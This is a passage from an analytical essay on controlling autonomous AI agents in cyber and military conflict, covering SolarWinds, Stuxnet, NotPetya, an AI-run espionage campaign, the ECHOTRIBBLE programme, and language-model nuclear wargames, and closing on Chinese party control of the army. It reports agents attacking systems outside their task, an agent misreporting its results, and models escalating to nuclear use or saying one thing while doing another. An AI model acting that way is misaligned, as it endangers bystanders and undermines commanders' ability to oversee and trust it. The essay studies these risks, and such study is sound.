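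The need to stay hidden also limits collection. Suppose a spying agent has access to n equally valuable computers, and each new break-in carries a 2% risk of discovery. If discovered, the agent loses access to all of them. Attempting one more break-in leaves it with an average of 0.98 × (n + 1) computers, which is more than n only when n is below 49. Even an agent that wants as much access as possible should therefore stop at 49.

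Russian spies behaved much like this in 2020, after hiding malicious code in an update from the American software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the update, but the spies exploited only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, less than 1% of those customers. A shortage of skilled staff may also have held them back, and AI agents would ease that shortage.

A spy who is about to lose access anyway no longer has a reason to stop. In early 2021 Chinese hackers were quietly using flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Shortly before Microsoft released a fix, they began breaking into vulnerable servers worldwide, including those of at least 30,000 American organizations by one early estimate, and left openings that criminals could use. An AI agent whose only goal was to keep its own access would have done the same, regardless of the diplomatic damage to its government.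 The United States and its allies jointly condemned the campaign that July.

### Persistent engagement

In 2018 the United States adopted persistent engagement, a military doctrine that also has no end state. US Cyber Command, which runs the armed forces' cyber operations, called for continuous contact with adversaries in cyberspace. Its forces would "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile activity at its source in foreign networks, even in peacetime.

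Its best-known defence is *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), by Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett. They argue that deterrence fits cyberspace badly because networks keep states in constant contact, and most intrusions do too little damage to justify a war. A state that waits for a serious attack before responding lets its rivals gain a little every day. On this view, the lack of an end state is realistic, since new software keeps bringing new flaws to exploit. They also expect rivals to learn through repeated contact which actions provoke a strong response, and so to settle on unspoken limits.

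Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, doubts that the contact will calm either side. In *The Implications of Persistent (and Permanent) Engagement in Cyberspace* (2019), he warned that each side might see the other's forward defence as aggression and respond with more of its own. Cyberspace worsens this security dilemma. As Feaver and Geers point out, an attacker must spy on a network before attacking it, so a victim that finds an intruder has to treat the intrusion as possible preparation for war. Another critic, Max Smeets, worries about allies, whose networks American forces may have to enter to reach an adversary.

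An endless campaign can consist of operations that each end. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political propaganda in the United States. The operation had one target and lasted a few days at most. The danger is in giving an agent the goal of the whole campaign instead of a single operation. The doctrine makes that easy, because an order to contest an adversary wherever it operates would be open-ended and would still seem orthodox.

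### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves between machines, acted without human input long before AI agents existed. The worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, although neither has admitted this.

Stuxnet's attack code was built for a narrow target. According to the security company Symantec, it looked for a particular type of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 motor drives from two manufacturers, running at speeds typical of centrifuges. It altered the speeds to damage the machines only when it found this setup. On other computers it did little except try to spread, and it was programmed to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. It may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz.

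Yet Stuxnet also infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The earliest known version spread only through the project files that Siemens engineers shared. Its makers later gave it several ways to cross ordinary networks, possibly because they had lost their first route into the isolated plant, but they kept strict limits on what it could damage.

Those limits protected bystanders' machinery, but the spread exposed the operation. Feaver and Geers suggest that a simple coding error may have given it away, and that Iran may have waited two years before retaliating against the oil company Saudi Aramco, the Qatari gas company RasGas and several American banks. If so, most of the harm fell on companies that had no part in the decision.

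On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released the worm NotPetya through a hijacked update to M.E.Doc, a program that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes. Using M.E.Doc aimed the worm at Ukraine, but nothing confined it to that country. It spread to any Windows computer it could reach through a company's network and made the data unreadable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data. The worm had no expiry date, and its makers could not recall it.

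Andy Greenberg's *Sandworm* (2019) reports that NotPetya brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. An office in Kyiv could pass the worm to its parent company abroad, so Microsoft saw infections in 64 other countries on the first day. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the American drug maker Merck about $870 million. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

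NotPetya also infected Russian companies, including the state oil producer Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. Rosneft said it switched to a backup system and kept producing oil. There is no public total for Russian losses, but they were probably a small fraction of the damage elsewhere. Russia denied responsibility, and the American and British governments did not publicly blame it until February 2018. The United States imposed sanctions a month later. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the loss L to the owner was small and the harm to bystanders was huge. A state has the least reason to hold back under those conditions.

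Even so, Russia later took more care to limit the spread of its attacks. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that in the first months of the full-scale invasion, Russian forces tried to confine their data-destroying software to particular networks inside Ukraine. They did not always succeed in limiting the damage. An attack on the satellite company Viasat also cut the remote link to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Nobody outside the Russian government knows why it changed its methods, but fear of drawing in NATO is a plausible reason. If that is correct, Russia accepted tighter limits than it had five years before, even though it was fighting a much larger war.

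### Defence at machine speed

If a worm can disable a bank in 45 seconds, the victim has no time to ask a minister for permission to respond. Feaver and Geers conclude that even predelegated authority, which American presidents once gave nuclear commanders, may be too slow, so defenders will have to automate part of their response. They expect the conditions on this authority to be looser than those for nuclear weapons, because nobody can list in advance the attacks hackers will invent.

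But their argument mostly supports delegating defence. A defender can block malicious code without knowing who sent it, but striking back requires knowing the source, and investigators often trace an attack only as far as another hacked computer. In 2008 malicious code got into the networks of US Central Command, including classified ones. Officials suspected a foreign intelligence service, perhaps a Russian one, but could not be certain, so an automated counterattack might have hit the wrong country. They banned flash drives throughout the armed forces, since one had carried the code in.

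Feaver and Geers (2017) also doubted that cyber attacks happen at machine speed. An attacker has to go through many steps, most at a human pace, and defenders can catch the attacker at any of them. AI agents weaken this argument because they can do the intermediate steps quickly too.

The US Army has begun to prepare for such attacks. In April 2026 it held an exercise with technology companies about a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). AFCEA, a military communications association, describes the scenario as thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once. One result was Project Griffin, in which agents would detect intrusions and respond together with a human operator. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents might "perhaps in the future" respond on their own, DefenseScoop reports.

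Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told Breaking Defense that the exercise's main lesson was the need to decide how much risk to accept from agents. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," he said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. In October he said that a human remained in the loop for all of the agents' work, while a board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). The board approves specific tasks, so even an agent it released would have a bounded mission. Eubank says an agent can finish in two days what takes a support officer six months, so the temptation to release more of them is strong.

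### An espionage campaign run mostly by an AI agent

In mid-September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators deceived the model by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms who were testing defences.

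Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and kept three decisions for themselves during the operation: whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and what data to take. Between these decisions, the agent navigated the victims' networks on its own and judged which information was valuable. Its task was quite open within each approved stage, but it could not move to the next stage without permission.

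These approvals took the attackers little time. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes on review. If shorter reviews went with shorter tasks, human control added only about 3–6% to the time. One operator could in principle supervise about twenty such agents.

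The attackers also had a practical reason to check the agent's work, because it sometimes reported passwords that failed or presented public information as secret. They may check less as models become more reliable. But choosing what to steal would still carry political risk, and a spy agency might want to make that choice itself even if the agent never made a mistake.

The account comes from one company, which could see only its own model's activity and published no technical traces for others to check. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point call the campaign the first documented autonomous cyber attack. That description fits the tactical work better than the campaign as a whole. They also warn of a "control deficit", because agentic AI is spreading faster than the means to use it responsibly.

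### ECHOTRIBBLE

US Army Cyber Command is developing ECHOTRIBBLE, a tool that would send AI agents through computer networks to find and "neutralize" targets. It would apparently leave people fewer decisions to make once an operation has begun. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document for contractors that calls the programme "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralizing could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target".

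According to the programme's public web page, the tool must "operate with minimal human oversight", including in networks with no outside connection. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies submitted 65 proposals and that the organizers chose one on 8 October 2026 without naming the company. They planned to have a prototype around 23 November. In an example from the public slides, the software lands on a laptop and makes copies of itself for other devices on the same network.

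In press accounts of the documents, humans make their decisions before the attack. *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Markovic, 2026) reports that operators can set triggers that determine what to attack and where. The agents would then report back as little as possible and erase themselves when finished. The accounts mention no requirement for approval of each attack, but the full documents are not public and may include one. The Army did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026).

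Whether this is an open-ended agent depends mainly on the triggers. If they specify one server, the agent has a bounded mission with a clear end, but if they describe a class, such as any computer that helps to control enemy drones, the agent decides which computers qualify and may never run out of targets. The documents' phrase "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets" fits either reading. Self-erasure is a stopping condition, but it works only if the agent correctly recognizes that its task is over.

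Stuxnet's history suggests that a cyberweapon's route may be harder to control than its target. Experts told Biddle that agents might pass through civilian networks, such as those of a water utility or a small business, and damage them on the way. Unlike a worm, which follows fixed rules for spreading, an agent can invent a new route when it meets an obstacle. Developers have already had trouble confining agents, and in 2026 some attacked systems outside their task during testing.

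| | What it may damage or take | Where it may spread | What stops it | Human decisions after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | One industrial configuration | Any Windows computer within reach | An expiry date | None inside the isolated plant |
| NotPetya | Data on any Windows computer within reach | Any connected network | Nothing built in | None |
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | Data that operators approve | Networks of about 30 chosen organizations | Operators withhold approval | Three kinds of approval |
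| ECHOTRIBBLE, as planned | Whatever fits the triggers | Other devices on the way to the target | Self-erasure after the task | "Minimal human oversight" |

### What makes governments hold back

Governments have turned down cyber attacks because they could not predict how far the effects would spread. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American planners considered freezing Saddam Hussein's bank accounts by hacking the Iraqi financial system. The New York Times reported in 2009 that officials never approved the attack, partly because they feared the disruption would reach banks in the Middle East, Europe and the United States. The attack might therefore have hurt the country that launched it, whereas NotPetya did its attacker little harm. Countries whose economies depend heavily on computers have the most to lose when their own attacks spread.

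Intelligence services also have reasons to oppose an attack. Disabling a computer usually ends the spying on it and may reveal how the service broke in, a method it could be using in many other places. If a human source supplied a password, an investigation could lead to that person. An agent inside one network can't consider these risks unless someone tells it about the other operations, and the enemy could then learn those secrets by capturing the software. Someone who knows about the other operations therefore has to decide whether an attack is worth the loss.

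American law and policy give that decision to senior officials, though less firmly than before. A 2012 directive required the president's approval for cyber operations with significant consequences. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with a policy that allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. This is predelegation for attack, which Feaver and Geers thought political leaders would be reluctant to grant. It shortens the chain of approval but does not remove it. The department must still notify Congress of sensitive operations within 48 hours, though a worm like NotPetya could do most of its damage long before then.

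Secrecy gives an agent's owner a reason to keep it selective, because an agent that attacks too many computers is more likely to reveal itself. But secrecy also weakens the commander's control. Each message the agent sends back can reveal it, which is why ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are supposed to report so little. A commander who receives no reports cannot tell whether an agent is waiting patiently or has entered the wrong network, and cannot safely recall it in either case. The less an agent can communicate, the more of its limits the commander has to set before deploying it.

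## Simulated crises: unpredictable to the enemy, predictable to the commander

A commander who cannot watch or recall an agent needs to know beforehand what it might do, but an enemy who also knows this can exploit it. Commanders therefore want to surprise the enemy without being surprised themselves. This is easy to achieve as long as the commander can list the agent's possible moves in advance, so the need for surprise does not in itself favour an agent with no limits.

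### Random choice within limits

Suppose one guard has to protect two sites, worth 60 and 40. An enemy will attack one of them and destroy it unless the guard is there. If the guard always protects the more valuable site, the enemy attacks the other, and the defender loses 40. The guard can do better by choosing at random each night. If the guard is at the first site with probability q, the defender loses an average of 60 × (1 − q) when the enemy attacks that site and 40 × q when it attacks the second.

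| Chance that the guard is at the first site | Average loss if the enemy attacks the first site | Average loss if the enemy attacks the second site |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40 |
| 70% | 18 | 28 |
| 60% | 24 | 24 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 |

An enemy who knows the odds will attack wherever the average loss is larger, so the defender should make the two average losses equal. At 60%, the average loss is 24 wherever the enemy attacks.

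This mixed strategy works even if the enemy has read the plan, as long as the result of each night's draw stays secret. The commander knows the two permitted posts, the odds and the worst possible loss of 60. An agent with these orders would be on a bounded mission, and it would probably follow them better than a person, since people are bad at choosing randomly. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on similar mathematics to vary their checkpoints and dog patrols.

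### Moves that nobody foresaw

A learning system may find a move that no one anticipated. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated only one human player in 10,000 would have chosen. The move astonished expert commentators but could do no harm, because Go, unlike war, lets a player do little except place a stone on the board.

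Suppose the agent directing the guard discovers that it could instead raid the enemy's camp across the border. The raid would cut the average loss from 24 to 10, but it might start a wider war. A commander who has never considered a raid will not have estimated that risk, and an agent that counts only losses at the two sites will ignore it. An agent that counted only territory would have ignored the same risk in Korea.

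Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes predictability from understandability. Predictability is how well people can anticipate what a system will do, and understandability is how well they can explain why it does it. After long testing, an officer might correctly predict that a drone will ignore ambulances but not know how it recognizes them. The prediction could fail in a country where ambulances are a different colour. The raid is the reverse case, because its purpose is easy to understand but nobody predicted it.

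Armed forces could let an agent search for new moves in simulations and have officers decide which to add to the permitted list. They would keep much of the agent's inventiveness, and understandability would help the officers judge each proposal. They would lose only the moves that the agent discovers during a mission and cannot wait for approval.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Some strategists have seen an advantage in weapons that their owner cannot fully control. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling asked how a state could credibly threaten a war that would ruin it too. He compared this to two people in a boat, one of whom threatens to tip it over. Rocking the boat is a more convincing threat, because the boat might then tip over whether or not anyone wants it to. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

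Suppose a rival occupies an island worth 10 to each side, and each side would lose 1,000 in a war. The rival won't believe that anyone would start such a war on purpose. But suppose the other state installs a device that has a 2% chance of starting a war unless the rival leaves. If the rival stays, it takes on an expected loss of 20 to keep something worth 10, so it should leave. The state that installed the device gains 10 if the rival leaves and loses an expected 20 if it stays. Installing the device therefore makes sense only if that state is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will leave.

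Schelling described such a device as a "little black box". Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, suggests that a rival has less reason to test a threat if an AI system responds automatically to the rival's actions and its owner has explained this openly. Backing down may also damage prestige less when the danger comes from a machine instead of an opponent's resolve. But nobody could stop the machine if a fault or a hacker set it off, and Johnson concludes that the risk outweighs any likely gain in bargaining. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

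It is harder to see how a state could gain from an open-ended agent it visibly cannot restrain. The rival would have to believe the agent was beyond its owner's control, and outsiders cannot easily inspect software. A threat also works only if the rival will be safe once it complies. An agent ordered to gain as much as possible would keep attacking after the rival had left the island, so the rival would have no reason to leave. Schelling's argument instead supports a machine that nobody can recall but that has a narrow trigger and stops when the rival gives way. Such a machine would be very dangerous, but its mission would be bounded.

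*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, describes a wargame in which human players switched their forces to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that calm a crisis. Their study was exploratory, but it suggests that a state might want more autonomy partly to signal resolve to its enemy, a source of demand that the argument from competition leaves out. This would still be a demand for autonomy rather than for open-ended goals.

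### Language models in command

In other experiments, language models play the leaders. These experiments provide little evidence about whether states would demand open-ended agents, because the model replaces the person who would decide whether to field it, and its goals come from the researchers' instructions. They are more useful for studying control failures, since they show how an agent with a leader's authority might surprise the people who gave it that authority.

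*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early test. Copies of one model governed eight imaginary countries for fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. They scored the actions by severity and found no significant de-escalation over time in any combination. In a scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that predicted the jumps.

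The four models with safety training rarely chose nuclear weapons. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did, and the other two did in about 0.2% of their actions or less. GPT-4-Base, a version without such training, chose them about 7% of the time and once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." So an army that removed a model's safety training to make it more willing to fight might also make it harder to control.

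Payne, who works at King's College London, studied longer crises with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

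Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The 95% figure appears to count every action ranked at or above a tactical strike, including threats against cities, so actual use may have been less common. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the 95% as threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

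GPT-5.2 would have given a commander the worst surprise. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models, but with a deadline it won six out of eight. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 is a tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out war. Its opponents had come to predict restraint and did not predict the change. An army that had tested the model only without deadlines could have made the same mistake.

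Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was accidental. Two of the three all-out wars began this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen lesser nuclear actions. In one case the model had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". If an agent stays just short of a disastrous step, a single accident can still lead to that step.

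The games are also a weak test of Schelling's idea. Gemini's actions matched its announcements half the time, compared with over 70% for the other two models, and its written reasoning described this unpredictability as a tool. It won a third of its games against other models, the lowest share of the three. Across all the games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. If governments responded the same way, the owner of the black box in the island example would lose heavily on average. But governments may respond differently, and Gemini may have lost for other reasons.

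### Rules, prompts and missing advisers

The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. In each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of strategic attack counted in full only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see each option's numerical value, but they could see how territory shifted. A side could even win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, unless both sides launched one in the same turn. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a commentary on the study, questions the design and interpretation of the accident rule, under which accidents could only make matters worse.

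The instructions also encouraged escalation. One scenario told the players that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another that defeat would destroy their country's independence. Both scenarios had deadlines, so, as Payne concedes, the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a far larger study, found much less nuclear use. It used 151 scenarios, half of them about crises, and varied the country and the wording. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

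Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If every decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rules and the pressure of a long crisis may explain much of the rest. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) therefore goes too far in treating Payne's games as proof that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons.

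Jensen and colleagues' results on consistency are more troubling for a commander. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The guard's choice was also random, but the commander had set the odds to suit the danger. Nobody had set the models' odds, and an officer who asked a model once would not learn them. A consistent model is not necessarily restrained either, as Gemini gave the most consistent answers in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

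The wording and language of a prompt can also change what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the final round of an invented crisis and changed only the language of the prompt. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion. A staff officer could therefore change an agent's behaviour unintentionally by rephrasing an order.

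In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating such games as evidence about how people would fight. They suspect that models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic texts on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Far fewer authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after its first strikes. If this explanation is right, developers could reduce the escalation by using different training material.

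The models in Payne's games also had no human advisers to argue with them. During the Korean War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave Truman strong military reasons to keep the war limited. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", and that armed forces use these systems to advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). A leader can reject bad advice, so the games probably overstate the danger from an AI adviser. But Rivera and colleagues warn that automation bias could leave the model making the decisions in practice.

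### Experts and models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a war game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game. The players first recommended rules of engagement for a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired, killing or injuring members of China's maritime militia, and the players had to plan a response.

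The game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were not more like the experts. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

The simulated teams were poor substitutes for real advisers. Their members hardly disagreed, maintaining what the researchers called "a farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results.

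The president's instructions listed three priorities in this order: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. When the researchers added this list to the prompt, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels and to use the AI weapon in fully automatic mode. An officer who had added the list to prevent escalation would therefore have made it more likely. The model may have given the first priority far more weight than the third.

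The experts' choices also provide some evidence about demand. The researchers told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and they varied how well its crew had trained. Neither difference significantly affected what the teams recommended, though a study of only 48 teams could have missed a small effect. If officials pay as little attention to reliability as this suggests, they may field agents that fail too often to justify using them.

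Participants in another tabletop game, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, took the risk of accidents more seriously. According to Breaking Defense, they concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China rejected or broke them. In terms of the earlier worked example, they thought restraint was the better choice whatever the rival did. But rules for avoiding collisions reduce military advantage only slightly, so this was an easier choice than limiting what a weapon may attack.

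A Belfer Center assessment also predicts that senior American policymakers would limit autonomous weapons if China actually blockaded Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because advanced AI models are so hard to understand. A blockade would leave them time to think. They might choose differently if they expected to lose a war within days, and no wargame can make its players fear that the way a government would.

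## China: party control of the army and autonomous weapons

The governments in the earlier cases mostly feared foreign enemies. Many rulers also fear their own generals, who have the weapons to overthrow them, and so want control over their forces even where accidents would do them little harm. China is the most important case because it is the rival Americans usually have in mind when they argue for faster military AI with fewer limits.

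### Why rulers fear their own armies

Peter Feaver, who named the always/never problem in nuclear command, sees a similar problem in every government's dealings with its army. He wrote in *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996) that a state needs armed forces strong enough to do whatever civilians ask, yet subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorize. His book *Armed servants* (2003) treats this as a principal-agent problem. Officers can "work" by doing what the government wants or "shirk" by following their own preferences. Their choice depends on whether they expect the government to catch and punish shirking.

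Suppose an officer would gain 10 by ignoring an order and lose 50 if the government found out. The officer does better by obeying if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Closer monitoring raises that chance, but the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* points out that governments monitor less intrusively when monitoring costs more.

The threat of punishment works less well against a coup, because officers who succeed remove the people who would punish them. Rulers therefore try to make coups hard to organize, a practice political scientists call coup-proofing. They split the armed forces into rival organizations that can block one another, place political officers beside commanders, and promote for loyalty over skill. Splitting the forces can provoke the officers who stand to lose from it, a risk that *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines.

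These measures also weaken armies in battle. Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, examines how North Vietnam, South Vietnam, Iraq and Iran handled promotion, training, command and information, and argues that regimes facing serious coup threats adopt practices that waste their military strength. Iraq is a useful case because it changed its practices during its war with Iran. Early in the war, Saddam Hussein kept tight personal control over his commanders and limited their training. After heavy defeats in 1986, he let selected units train realistically and gave their officers more freedom. In April 1988 those units retook the Faw peninsula in less than two days. Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq also used chemical weapons, so the new practices do not fully explain the victory.

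Coup-proofing can also make a regime more vulnerable at home. Powell (2017) studied authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 and found that heavy coup-proofing went with a considerably higher risk of civil war, but only where the risk of a coup was also high. His explanation is that a leader who fears a coup hesitates to send his best-armed units against rebels because he needs them for his own protection.

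### The party commands the gun

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) serves the Chinese Communist Party, which founded it before there was a communist state. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the party. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official, calls this the "absolute leadership of the party over the military" in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). In the same article, the Singapore-based scholar James Char says that whoever controls the PLA controls the party. A Chinese leader therefore has to worry about both the generals and the politicians who befriend them.

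Each unit from the regiment upwards has a political commissar who shares authority with its commander. A party committee, usually with the commissar as its secretary, decides major questions collectively and strongly influences promotions. In an emergency the commander may act alone but must report to the committee afterwards. Under this system a plotter would have to win over or deceive the commissar. The drawback is that, outside emergencies, a unit needs more people's agreement before it can do anything important.

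As well as relying on commissars, Xi Jinping, who leads both the party and the army, has removed senior officers. In October 2025 the party announced the expulsion of nine, including Miao Hua, who had run the commissar system. In January 2026 the defence ministry placed two more generals under investigation. Zhang Youxia was Xi's deputy on the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and Liu Zhenli was chief of the commission's Joint Staff Department. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) announced their expulsion on 21 September. AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026) reports that the official charges included bribery and being "disloyal and dishonest to the Party". Observers had considered Zhang to be Xi's closest ally in the army, and the two men's fathers had been close friends.

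Five of the commission's seven seats are now empty. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) notes that the only member left besides Xi, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim also cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership positions have permanent holders.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this has weakened the PLA, partly because China has not fought a war since 1979. The PLA's exercises and weapons tests continue, and Tian argues that removing corrupt officers makes an army fight better, which is plausible where officers have bought their posts or sold contracts. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute expects upheaval on this scale to hamper a complex operation such as an invasion of Taiwan. Lim points out that Xi could fill the commission at a single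 meeting of the party's Central Committee but has not done so. Xi seems to accept some loss of readiness in exchange for loyalty.

### What Chinese military writers expect from AI

Chinese officers have written about AI in command for years, and many hope above all for speed. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, an American research organization's survey of 52 Chinese articles from 2017 to 2020, describes writers who expect AI to speed up the whole cycle from observing an enemy to acting. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which draws on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022, found that defence scholars saw a unique opportunity to catch up with or overtake the United States, though many feared that the PLA was behind in fielding the technology. The argument from competition requires that both sides think they could gain such an advantage by moving first.

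Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, reports that PLA researchers see an AI "command brain" as the next step, though a distant one. Better simulations would help train both this system and officers who have never fought. The researchers list unreliable systems, poor data, a shortage of talent and political risk among the obstacles.

The army's official newspaper, the PLA Daily, says that a human commander must keep the final say. An article on 31 December 2024 called for AI to remain "a tool guided by human judgment", according to SCMP's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Lim searched the newspaper's coverage by keyword and counted 45 articles in 2018 that asserted the commander's final authority over AI, and 153 in 2025. The number linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so most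 of the increase matches the growth in coverage of the subject. The newspaper's usual reason is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Its articles frame the argument in terms of battle and command more than twenty times as often as in terms of party control. Lim suggests that this may be the officer corps defending its own position. The articles also show only what the army is willing to publish, and the weapons it builds may not follow the same principle.

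Academic writers are more openly worried. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews more than 50 Chinese articles, mostly by people in the PLA or the defence industry. Scholars affiliated with the air force wrote that AI would "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises, and others feared that autonomous systems could push opponents towards "infinite escalation". Some expected the race to make countries field systems before testing them properly. These fears conflict with official Chinese doctrine, which holds that China can control a crisis and benefit from it. Bresnick saw no sign that the doctrine was about to change.

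Rong and Hu (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, took the argument furthest. Both work at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. Writing in the PLA Daily about AI as capable as humans, they asked whether anyone could give it the authority to fire. They thought it would deter an enemy much less without that authority, but that granting it would let machines decide over human lives. They also expected such AI to favour the attacker, giving each side a reason to strike first, which is the security dilemma in its worst form. They doubted that people could supervise something more intelligent than themselves and concluded that AI must remain subject to human control. The translator found no visible follow-up in later PLA writing, which turned to more practical matters.

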